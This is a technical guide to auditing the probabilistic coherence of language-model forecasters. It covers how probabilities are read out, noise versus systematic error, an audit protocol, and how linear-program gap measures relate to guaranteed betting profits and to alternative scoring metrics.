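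A bare prompt resembles the input from software that always sends the same text. Chatbot users add remarks about themselves, so an audit of a chatbot should include some prompts with such remarks.

Andrews and Sarkar warn that all their results come from one kind of forecast. They varied the elicitation procedure only for GPT-OSS-120B, and they have not shown that the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same under another procedure. They chose that model partly because early tests on other data suggested it was unusually coherent, so the size of the effects may be quite different for other models.

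### Reading out the probability

An auditor can get a probability from a language model in several ways, which often give different numbers. The simplest is to ask the model to write one, which is what a chatbot's user sees. If the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible token (the word or part of a word it produces at each step), they can also ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the first token is "yes". Software that sorts or filters messages may use this number because it takes only one step to compute. An auditor can also sample many answers and count how often they agree, which mimics a system that decides by majority vote.

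Li and colleagues compared written numbers with first-token probabilities in Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared both with Jev. They used 160 items with three possible labels each: 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. For each label, they asked one question about whether it applied and another about whether it did not, which made 480 negation pairs.

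| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The two Qwen columns come from the same model and questions, but the errors go in opposite directions. With first-token probabilities, the model seems too inclined to reject statements. For the label "entailment", which means that the first sentence guarantees the second, the averages were 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". With written numbers, the model seems slightly too inclined to accept statements.

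Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap between Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities:

- **Confidence.** A system that answers near 0 or 1 has less room for error. On the 253 pairs where both systems gave the label a similar probability, the average errors were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen.
- **Double negatives.** "Not contradiction" is hard to read. Without the two labels that have this problem, the gap widened, to 0.057 against 0.385.
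- **Other first tokens.** Qwen could have begun its reply with something other than yes or no. The gap was almost the same when the researchers kept only answers for which yes and no had at least 80% of the probability between them.
- **Rounding.** Qwen's error was 0.293 with two decimals and 0.292 without rounding.

The researchers ran Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off. They did not test paraphrases, and wording may account for part of Jev's error. When they described the same event as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average, which is nearly as large as its negation error.

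The number of decimals limits how small an incoherence a check can detect. Jev returns two decimals, so rounding can shift each answer by up to 0.005, and a coherent negation pair can add up to 1.01. But asking for more decimals doesn't guarantee a finer answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen wrote only eight different numbers in 960 answers, and 70% of its answers were 0.05 or 0.95. Those two values add up to 1, so they can satisfy a negation check, but the probabilities of three exclusive labels can't add up to 1 using only those values. The closest they can get is 0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.05.

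*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a finer-grained estimate that averages over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. For example, if a model writes 95 but also gave substantial probability to a first digit of 8, the average is lower than 95. The method suits an audit of software that uses such averages, but a chatbot's users never see them.

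A readout can also pass a check because it varies too little to fail. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) measured a Qwen model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions. Some questions had two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A model should be at least as confident about the second step, once it knows the director, as about the whole question. Written and first-token confidences were mostly close to 1, and they broke this rule in only 4.9% of cases. Confidence measured as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed broke it in 31.0%.

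The near-certain readouts failed badly on a different check. The confidences for conflicting answers to one question should add up to 1, but their sum exceeded 1 by about 4 to 5 on average, because the model gave each answer a confidence near 1. Shares of sampled answers always add up to 1, so they pass this check automatically.

The auditor should therefore use the same readout as the deployed system, and choose it before seeing any results to avoid picking the most flattering one. Even for calibration, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice between written and token confidence can depend on the measure used to compare them.

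### Random noise and systematic incoherence

Suppose a predictor's probabilities for A and not A add up to 1.1 in one pass and 0.9 in the next. The averaged probabilities add up to 1, so the fault was random noise. If both passes give 1.1, averaging changes nothing, and the incoherence is systematic. A user who sees only one answer is exposed to both kinds of error, but a developer can reduce the noise by asking several times and averaging the answers.

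For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging up to five answers reduced the profit only modestly. Andrews and Sarkar used a different random seed for each pass, but 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so there was little noise to remove.

Li and colleagues estimated a noise floor, the error that a coherent system would show if its answers varied as much between repeats as the tested system's. If s and n are the answers to a statement and its negation, and the subscripts mark the two repeats, the floor is the average of

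|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2.

The division by √2 is needed because the difference between two noisy readings varies √2 times as much as a single reading. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its error of 0.064. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the floor was 0.006 and the error was 0.293. Both systems' incoherence was therefore mostly systematic.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). Expressions with more plus terms than minus terms came out above zero, as they do when people answer. The models' answers also varied when a question was repeated, most for probabilities near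 0.5 and least for those near 0 or 1.

A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler predicts both patterns. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ, draws N random cases from it, and combines the result with a prior centred on 50%. If β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this equals 0.8 × θ + 0.1. In the earlier rain example, the true probabilities were 0.5 for Boston, 0.1 for New York only and 0.6 for at least one city. The average answers would be 0.50, 0.18 and 0.58, so the two parts would add up to 0.10 more than the whole. Negation pairs would still add up to 1 on average. For example, 0.7 and 0.3 would become 0.66 and 0.34.

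Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word leads to similar behaviour. A rival theory, in which noise distorts coherent probabilities, also fits their results.

The sampler's random draws are hard to reconcile with GPT-OSS-120B's answers. With the same N and β, five answers about an event with θ = 0.5 would all agree only about one time in 400. A fixed pull towards 50%, without any random draws, could still contribute to this model's incoherence. But such a pull can't explain Qwen's first-token results, because it would leave the sums for negation pairs at 1 and push the sum for three exclusive labels above 1. Qwen's sums averaged 0.74 for negation pairs and 0.71 for the three labels.

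OpenAI's GPT-5 also shows little sign of noise. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) asked it about state results in the 2020 US presidential election. Its probabilities for an event and its negation added up almost exactly to 1, and its answers fitted a theory without noise better than newer versions of the theory that include noise. It still sometimes gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of its parts. Randomness may therefore play a smaller role than Zhu and Griffiths saw in the models of 2023, but some systematic errors remain.

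Noise can also come from the wording. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on questions that depend on a latent variable, an unobserved fact that the model has to infer. In one example, the model sees a news source's track record and estimates the probability that a factory will close. It also estimates the probability that the source is careful, the probability of closure if the source is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The average of the last two, weighted by how likely each case is, should match the direct answer.

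Potash measured the gap between the two on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. He asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated the size of the persistent gap from

(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − σ²/3,

where σ² is the variance between wordings. The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers. If one question's gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, nearly all of the incoherence is persistent. If they are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, none of it is.

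Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, and nearly the same noise. Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40), and GLM's was 0.11 (0 to 0.25). Potash concludes that averaging several samples would remove most of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's. But the intervals overlap, so this difference is uncertain. Potash put each wording to the models only once, so the noise he measured combines chance with the effect of wording. If GLM gives a fixed answer to each wording, repeating one wording will not help, and the developer would have to average over several wordings.

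Four of the seven models had a persistent gap clearly above zero: Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.35), Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.27) and GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08). More reasoning did not seem to help. When the same model reasoned for longer about one wording than another, its answers were neither more nor less coherent.

Small samples can also create apparent violations. In Matta and colleagues' test, a confidence of 0.7 measured from 16 sampled answers has a standard error of about 0.11, so two equal confidences will often appear in the wrong order. Some of the 31.0% is probably due to chance.

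### A protocol to write down before starting

The auditor of a forecasting service whose users send one question at a time could fix the following points before the first query:

1. **Predictor.** Record the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the test, the reasoning setting, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the limit on the length of replies. Providers can change a closed model at any time.
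2. **Sessions.** Put every question in a new session without memory, in random order. Send a tenth of the question sets as joint queries as well, and report these separately.
3. **Prompt.** Save the full text. Use one plain version and two with remarks that real users might add, keeping the remark the same for all questions in a set.
4. **Wording.** Ask each question in three wordings that a person has checked for equivalence.
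5. **Readout.** Use the number that the user sees. Ask for four decimals, and report how many different values the model actually gives.
6. **Repetitions.** Ask each wording five times. Measure incoherence in each pass and average the results, since users see single answers. Then average the answers themselves and measure again, to find the systematic part. Test the cost on a small sample first: Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for the same number to Grok 4.7.
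7. **Failed replies.** Set a maximum number of retries and log the reason for each. Andrews and Sarkar needed 4,744 retries for 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors. Count refusals separately, because a model may refuse one question in a set and answer the others.
8. **Tolerance.** Work out the largest error that rounding can cause and estimate the noise floor from a pilot on questions that the main audit will not use. Set the pass mark from these two figures and from the size of error that would matter to a user.
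9. **Uncertainty.** Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related questions, as Andrews and Sarkar did with trading dates. Answers about the same day or text tend to go wrong together, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

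## Measuring how far a set of answers is from coherent

After collecting the answers, the auditor measures how far the list of probabilities is from the nearest coherent list. Simple arithmetic is enough for a single relation, such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. For a larger set of questions, a linear program tests every relation among the answers at once.

### The linear program

1. List the n events and their stated probabilities, p₁ to pₙ.
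2. List the atoms, leaving out impossible combinations.
3. Write a matrix M with one row per event and one column per atom. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs on atom j, and 0 if it does not.
4. Let π be a set of non-negative weights on the atoms that add up to 1. Under these weights, event i has probability (Mπ)ᵢ, the total weight of its atoms. Find the weights that allow the smallest t for which

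−t ≤ (Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ ≤ t for every event i.

The result, t, is the maximum gap, which is the largest amount by which any answer must change to reach the nearest coherent list. It is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. As Andrews notes, the solving time grows only polynomially with the numbers of events and atoms, though the number of atoms can double with each new event.

For example, the first section's three answers about a stock return concern events with three atoms: the return falls in the lower bin (−1 to 0), in the upper bin (0 to 1), or outside both.

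| Event | Lower bin | Upper bin | Outside | Stated | Nearest coherent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | +1/3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | +1/3 |
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | −1/3 |

The first two answers add up to 0.0334 less than the third. The program splits this difference evenly, raising the first two answers and lowering the third by about 0.0111 each. The maximum gap is therefore 0.0111, which is also the profit the bettor could guarantee with the stakes in the last column.

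### Why the gap equals the bettor's profit

Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, positive if the bettor buys tickets and negative if the bettor sells them. The profit on atom j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. Doubling every stake doubles this profit, so without a limit on stakes any incoherence allows an unlimited gain. For that reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar instead require the sizes of all the stakes to add up to at most 1. Under this limit, the largest guaranteed profit equals the maximum gap:

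max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) = min over π of max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

To see why, imagine a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes, an opponent chooses the weights π, and the bettor receives the average profit under those weights. If the bettor moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the atom where those stakes do worst, so the bettor's best result is the largest guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap, so the opponent chooses the weights that make this gap as small as possible. The result is then the maximum gap. The average profit is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem the order of play doesn't change the result, and the largest guaranteed profit equals the maximum gap.

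The pair P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.4 is a simpler example. Its two atoms are A and not A. Putting a weight of 0.65 on A and 0.35 on not A changes each answer by 0.05. Selling half a ticket on each event earns 0.05 whatever happens. The weights prove that no bettor can guarantee more than 0.05, and the bets prove that no distribution comes closer. If an auditor publishes both the weights and the bets, anyone can check the result by hand.

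Other limits on the stakes correspond to other distances. Kato credits De Bona and Finger with proving in 2015 that limiting each stake separately corresponds to the sum of the gaps.

| Limit on the bettor | Equivalent distance | 0.7 and 0.4 | Three return bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stakes together at most 1 | Largest gap | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| Each stake at most 1 | Sum of the gaps | 0.100 | 0.033 |
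| Sum of squared stakes at most 1 | Euclidean distance | 0.071 | 0.019 |

A reported profit is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also states the limit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives another formula, for a predictor that revises its forecasts over time. Let D be the distance between the current forecast and the forecast the predictor expects, on average, to give after its next update. If the bettor's liability is limited, the guaranteed profit is at most a fraction D / (1 + D) of the initial wealth. For example, a predictor that gives rain a 70% chance today but expects its updated forecasts to average 60% has D = 0.1, so the guaranteed profit is at most about 9% of the initial wealth.

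### Finding the answers in conflict

The best stakes also show which answers conflict. In the return example, the program could have bet on all 14 answers about that day, but it used only three. Those three are incoherent by themselves. The bettor buys the tickets that are underpriced relative to the others and sells the overpriced ones.

The stakes don't show whether the model underestimated the narrow bins or overestimated the wide one. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (Thimm, 2009) proposes a way to divide the incoherence among the answers. Suppose, using numbers from one of Thimm's examples, that a predictor gives a flight an 80% chance of delay if it leaves in the afternoon, a 60% chance if it leaves in the morning, a 50% chance of leaving in the morning, and a 20% chance of delay overall. The first three answers imply a 70% chance of delay overall. Thimm's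 measure is the smallest total change that makes the answers coherent. Here it is 0.5, achieved by raising the last answer from 0.2 to 0.7.

Thimm divides this total among the answers using the Shapley value from game theory. The auditor adds the answers one at a time, notes how much each one increases the inconsistency, and averages its increases over all possible orders. The overall chance of delay receives 0.183 of the 0.5, the afternoon answer 0.15, the morning answer 0.117, and the chance of a morning departure 0.05. A large share is a reason to check an answer first, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. The overall chance of delay could be right if most flights really are on time, and the error would then lie in the other answers. The method also needs a separate calculation for every subset of answers, so four answers require 16 calculations and 14 require 16,384.

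The maximum gap measures only the worst conflict. Suppose a predictor answers 0.7 and 0.4 for an event and its negation, and 0.6 and 0.42 for an unrelated event and its negation. Correcting the second pair would leave the maximum gap at 0.05 but lower the sum of the gaps from 0.12 to 0.10. An auditor who wants a full list of conflicts can record the worst one, remove its answers and solve the program again, repeating these steps until the maximum gap falls below the tolerance.

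### Entering conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is a ratio, P(A and B) / P(B), and a ratio of unknown weights doesn't fit into a linear program. Thimm avoids the division. If the predictor states that P(A given B) = d, he requires

P(A and B) − d × P(B) = 0,

which is linear in the weights once d is known. In betting terms, the bettor buys a ticket on A at price d and gets the money back if B doesn't happen. The ticket's profit is 1 − d if both events occur, −d if B occurs without A, and 0 if B does not occur. These three numbers replace Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ in the row for that answer.

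For example, take the answers P(A) = 0.5, P(B given A) = 0.8 and P(A and B) = 0.3. The first two imply 0.4 for the third. The bettor buys one ticket on "A and B", sells one conditional ticket and sells 0.8 of a ticket on A:

- If both events occur, the profit is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1.
- If only A occurs, it is −0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.1.
- If A does not occur, it is −0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.1.

The stakes add up to 2.8, so the profit per unit staked is 0.1 / 2.8, or about 0.036.

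The program multiplies the error in a conditional probability by the probability of the condition, so if the condition has a 5% chance, an error of 0.2 counts as only 0.01. Rare conditions therefore need a separate check if they matter to the user.

The program can also miss a contradiction between conditional probabilities by setting the probability of their condition to zero. Suppose a predictor gives both "A given B" and "not A given B" a probability of 0.7, and the auditor never asks about B. The program sets P(B) to zero and finds no incoherence, because every bet is void when B is false. The auditor should ask for P(B) too, or treat B as certain when all the questions share that condition. Andrews and Sarkar did the latter for returns years ahead, where every question included the assumption that the company would still be on the stock market.

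### The logarithmic market maker

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor in a different way. They treat the predictor as a market maker whose price moves as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′ / p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't. Each further purchase costs more, so the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes. The score is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee by moving the prices to new values. For an event and its negation with stated probabilities p and q, it is

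−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With answers of 0.7 and 0.4, the trader moves the prices to about 0.652 and 0.348 and earns 0.011 whichever outcome occurs. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, and answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score roughly 0.01.

The score also depends on how the questions are related. If 0.7 and 0.4 are answers to two wordings of the same question, the score is 0.095, almost nine times as high, because the answers should be equal instead of adding up to 1.

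The logarithm makes this score sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Suppose a predictor gives a dam failure a probability of 0.001 when the question is worded one way and 0.02 when it is worded another way. An insurer would care about this twentyfold difference, but the maximum gap is only 0.0095, smaller than in the example with three return bins. The logarithmic score is 0.012, so the predictor fails the check.

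The same sensitivity means that rounding can cause a violation. If a coherent predictor rounds 0.995 and 0.005 up to 1.00 and 0.01, the pair scores just over 0.01 and fails. A predictor that gives probability 1 to both an event and its negation has an infinite score, which would make any average that includes it infinite. The auditor should decide in advance how to treat answers of exactly 0 and 1.

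### The frequentist metric and the Euclidean distance

The frequentist metric of Paleka and colleagues compares an error with the noise that a sound forecaster might produce. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports how often the event occurs. Its answers vary around the true probability p with variance p(1 − p) / n. For a negation pair, the metric is

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

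The small constant prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. Paleka and colleagues assumed the figure of 400, which sets how strict the test is, and did not estimate it from any model's behaviour.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) tests systems that combine answers from several models. It measures the Euclidean distance between a system's answers pᵢ and the nearest coherent answers (Mπ)ᵢ, which is √(Σᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ)²). For a statement and its negation, given probabilities p and q, this distance is |p + q − 1| / √2. For m mutually exclusive cases that cover every possibility, it is usually the absolute difference between their total probability and 1, divided by √m.

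The measures can rank the same answers differently:

| Answers | Maximum gap | Euclidean | Logarithmic | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 (negation) | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.149 |
| 0.99 and 0.05 (negation) | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.166 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 (negation) | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 and 0.72 (negation) | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.327 |
| 0.24 for each of five exclusive cases | 0.040 | 0.089 | 0.023 | not defined |

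The first pair is worse than the second by maximum gap, but better by the logarithmic and frequentist scores. Those two scores rank the third and fourth pairs differently from each other. The five cases are worse than the first pair by Euclidean distance, which adds up many small errors, but better by maximum gap.

Paleka and colleagues object that linear measures treat the pair 0.5 and 0.6 the same as the pair 0.89 and 0.01. Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the predictor. An error near 0 hardly matters to someone who acts only on probabilities above 50%, but it matters a great deal to someone insuring against disasters. The maximum gap is a good default because it covers all the relations in a set and is easy to interpret. An audit that includes rare events should also report the logarithmic score.

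### Violation rates

The share of checks that a predictor fails is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the failures. Suppose one predictor answers 0.5 and 0.59 to every negation pair. Another answers 0.5 and 0.7 to a tenth of the pairs and is coherent on the rest. Under the threshold of Paleka and colleagues, the first predictor never fails and the second fails 10% of the time, even though the first has a larger average maximum gap (0.045, compared with 0.01).

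The two rankings also differ for OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from forecasting sites. The model failed 48% of the disjunction checks and 65% of the checks on the equality linking conjunction and disjunction. But its average logarithmic score was higher for disjunction (0.11 against 0.09), so its disjunction failures were less frequent but larger on average.

The violation rate also depends on the choice of threshold. Paleka and colleagues set the thresholds of their two metrics to agree on simple negation pairs, but the same answers gave different violation rates on other checks. The rate for the split disjunction was 60% by the logarithmic score and 79% by the frequentist metric, and for total probability it was 47% and 69%. An auditor who reports a violation rate should therefore also report the threshold and the average size of the errors.

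### Comparing scores from different question sets

Adding a question can raise the maximum gap but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket and make the same profit as before.

For example, a predictor gives rain in Boston a probability of 0.5 and rain in New York 0.4. These answers are coherent, so the gap is 0. If the auditor also asks about rain in at least one of the cities and the predictor answers 0.95, the gap rises to 0.017, because 0.95 exceeds 0.5 + 0.4 by 0.05 and the program divides this excess evenly among the three answers. If the auditor then asks for the chance that Boston stays dry and the predictor answers 0.7, the gap rises to 0.1, even though the first two answers haven't changed.

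A predictor with a gap of 0.01 on 14 questions may therefore be no better than one with a gap of 0.03 on 40 questions. To compare them, the auditor has to ask both the same questions. Using different sets of the same size isn't enough, because the questions in one set may be more tightly related than those in the other.

Dividing by the number of answers causes a different problem, because adding an unrelated coherent answer then lowers the score. The four answers about the flight score 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, and adding one coherent answer about something else reduces this to 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. A developer could therefore improve the score by adding easy questions. Thimm proposes such a version of his measure and incorrectly states that it keeps the properties of the original, including that an unrelated answer leaves the score unchanged.

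### How much error to tolerate

Rounding sets the lowest sensible tolerance. Rounding a coherent list of answers can't create a maximum gap larger than the rounding error in a single answer, which is at most 0.00005 with four decimals or 0.005 with two, no matter how long the list is. But the sum of the gaps can grow with every answer, so rounding 14 answers to two decimals could create a sum as large as 0.07.

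Random variation also creates apparent incoherence. A distance can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the auditor averages the distances. Suppose a predictor is coherent on average, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its negation pairs will have an average maximum gap of about 0.011, as large as the one in the return example.

Averaging the answers first reduces this effect. The maximum gap is a convex function of the answers, so the gap of the averaged answers can't exceed the average of the gaps.

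When each probability is estimated as the share of yes answers among repeated samples, the auditor can calculate a limit on the noise in advance. Kotawala shows that for a coherent predictor with m questions and K samples each, the average squared Euclidean distance from coherence is at most m / (4K). For two questions and eight samples each, this limit is 0.0625, which corresponds to a distance of 0.25. Reducing that distance to 0.05 would take 200 samples per question.

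Rounding and noise determine what an audit can detect, but the pass mark should also depend on how the answers will be used, because that affects how much harm incoherence does. Kotawala estimated this harm using 1,770 bets on questions with known outcomes. A bettor divided the money in proportion to the stated probabilities, and Kotawala compared the result with the same bet after correcting the incoherence. He counted the quarter of bets with the largest losses as harmful. A threshold of 0.15 on the Euclidean distance flagged 25% of all bets and caught 91% of the harmful ones. A threshold of 0.22 flagged 14% and caught 51%. Under two other betting rules, which removed most of the incoherence themselves, correcting the probabilities made almost no difference.

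### Shared questions and many tests

Checks that share a question are not independent, because a single bad answer to a base question that appears in 20 checks can make all 20 fail. To allow for this kind of dependence, Andrews and Sarkar drew whole trading dates at random, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original sample. They did this 20,000 times, recalculated the average profit each time, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of those averages.

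In other subjects, families of related questions can overlap, because a check such as conjunction joins two base questions, and either one may also appear in other checks. Building separate families from the start is easiest. Otherwise, the auditor has to merge each group of connected checks into a single family, which leaves fewer independent units.

Large audits also produce some failures by chance. If a coherent predictor has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Even the 99% limit that Paleka and colleagues use would produce about 50 false failures in 5,000 two-sided checks on a forecaster with exactly the noise they assume. A few failures in such an audit are therefore weak evidence of incoherence, but a failure rate well above 1% is evidence of either incoherence or more noise than the test allows.

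Comparisons between models need the same caution. The 15 models in the stock-return experiment form 105 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about five pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level by chance. This hardly affects the finding that 101 pairs differed in coherence, but it could account for several of the 32 that differed in accuracy. An auditor can choose one main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold for each test. For example, dividing the 5% threshold by 105 keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%.

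Checking a predictor's results every day raises the risk that a coherent predictor will fail a check by chance. To avoid this, Kotawala uses a running score that grows when the squared distances exceed what noise could explain and shrinks when they don't. For a coherent predictor, the chance that this score ever reaches 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000, no matter when or how often the auditor looks. The score reached 10,000 after 16 groups of related questions for Meta's Llama-3.3-70b, 177 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and 422 for GPT-5.4-mini.

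Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had not crossed the limit after 603 groups, but this doesn't prove that the model is coherent. The test allows for the noise of yes-or-no samples. The models wrote probabilities, which usually vary less, so a small, persistent incoherence could stay below the limit indefinitely.

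## Auditing more answers than can be checked together

The linear program tests every relation among a set of answers, but it needs a list of the atoms. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have about a million atoms, forty have about a trillion, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. An auditor with hundreds of questions therefore has to test them in groups, which can miss contradictions that appear only when the groups are tested together.

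### Small checks that all pass

Suppose a predictor gives rain a probability of 0.5 in each of Boston, New York and Philadelphia. The auditor then asks, for each pair of cities, how likely it is that exactly one will get rain, and the predictor answers 0.8 all three times.

Each pair is coherent by itself. For Boston and New York, the auditor can put a weight of 0.4 on rain in Boston only, 0.4 on rain in New York only, 0.1 on rain in both and 0.1 on rain in neither. Similar weights work for the other two pairs. Each city is either wet or dry, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, but the predictor's add up to 2.4. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each pair collects 0.8 and pays out at most 0.667, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.133.

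Testing the cities in threes would reveal this contradiction, but it can miss contradictions that appear only in larger groups. The last column of the table shows the highest answer that the predictor can coherently give for every pair.

| Cities | Pairs | Most pairs that can differ at once | Highest coherent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.600 |
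| 6 | 15 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 21 | 12 | 0.571 |

If the predictor answers 0.6 for every pair, all groups of up to six cities pass and all groups of seven fail. If it answers 0.51, the smallest group that fails has 51 cities.

Conditional probabilities can conflict in the same way. In an example from Thimm, P(A given B) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A) = 0.1. Any two of these answers are compatible. But the first two imply that A and B occur together with probability 0.25, which is more than the probability of A.

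He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, describe an extreme case in which plain factual claims, equivalent to answers with probability 1, are inconsistent only when all of them are taken together. The case can be pictured as a ring of switches, with one claim about each neighbouring pair: either "these two are in the same position" or "these two are in different positions". Going once round the ring has to lead back to the starting position, so the claims are consistent only if the number of "different" claims is even. When that number is odd, removing any single claim makes the rest consistent, so an auditor who tests every group except the full set finds nothing wrong.

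### Groups that can be tested separately

An auditor can sometimes split a question set into groups and check each one separately without missing any contradiction. Suppose one group of questions concerns A and B, another concerns B and C, and the predictor gives one answer for P(B). If each group is coherent, the whole set is coherent too, because the auditor can build a distribution for all three events. B happens with its stated probability. The first group's distribution then gives the probability of A in each case, and the second group's gives the probability of C. Every stated answer still holds, because each concerns events within a single group.

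This doesn't work for the three cities because their pairs form a loop. Boston and Philadelphia differ only when exactly one of the other two pairs matches. Each of those pairs matches with probability 0.2, so Boston and Philadelphia can differ with probability at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, but the predictor gave 0.8.

The auditor should therefore try to arrange the groups in a chain or a branching tree, with each new group sharing one question with an earlier one. For example, a hundred days of rain forecasts have about 10³⁰ atoms, but if the questions link each day only to the next, 99 linear programs with four atoms each test the forecasts completely. If two groups have to share two events, the auditor should also ask for the probability that both occur, so that both groups use the same joint probabilities. Questions that form a loop belong in one group, as long as that group is small enough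 to check.

### Coherent components in an incoherent system

When software sends different questions to different models, the auditor does not choose how the questions are divided. In an example from Kotawala, one component gives a Republican victory a probability of 0.6, and another gives a Democratic victory 0.6. Each component is coherent on the question it received, but the system's answers add up to 1.2.

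Kotawala also tried this with four language models. Each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market debut by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from one particular sector: infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else. No model was told that the four sectors covered all the possibilities, and the four answers added up to 2.50.

Across 1,876 sets of related questions, between 33% and 94% of the combined answers were incoherent, depending on the type of relation. Partitions had the highest rate, followed by negations, disjunctions and conjunctions. These rates count any distance above zero as incoherent, so the ranking partly reflects how strict each relation is, as Kotawala's theory predicts.

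Kotawala proves that separate audits of the components are enough only if no relation links one component's questions to another's. If such a relation rules anything out, some coherent answers from the components will be incoherent together. Giving the models extra information from a search, telling them about the partition, and having another model combine the answers all failed to solve the problem or made it worse. If each component is coherent, letting every component answer every question and averaging their answers solves the problem, because an average of coherent lists is coherent. With four components, this requires four times as many answers.

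The auditor also has to state the relations between components. If one component receives "Will the bill pass by June?" and another receives "Will the bill pass by September?", the program treats the questions as unrelated until someone enters that a yes to the first implies a yes to the second. Auditors should therefore start with the system's full list of questions, before the software distributes them among components.

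### How hard the complete test is

When the questions form large loops, the auditor must determine whether any single distribution matches all the probabilities stated for a list of events. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability, and it is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

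Suppose a predictor gives probability 1 to each of a hundred statements about a seating plan, such as "Anna or Ben sits at table one" and "Ben and Carla sit at different tables". These answers are coherent only if some plan satisfies every statement. Checking coherence therefore means solving the seating puzzle, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of guests.

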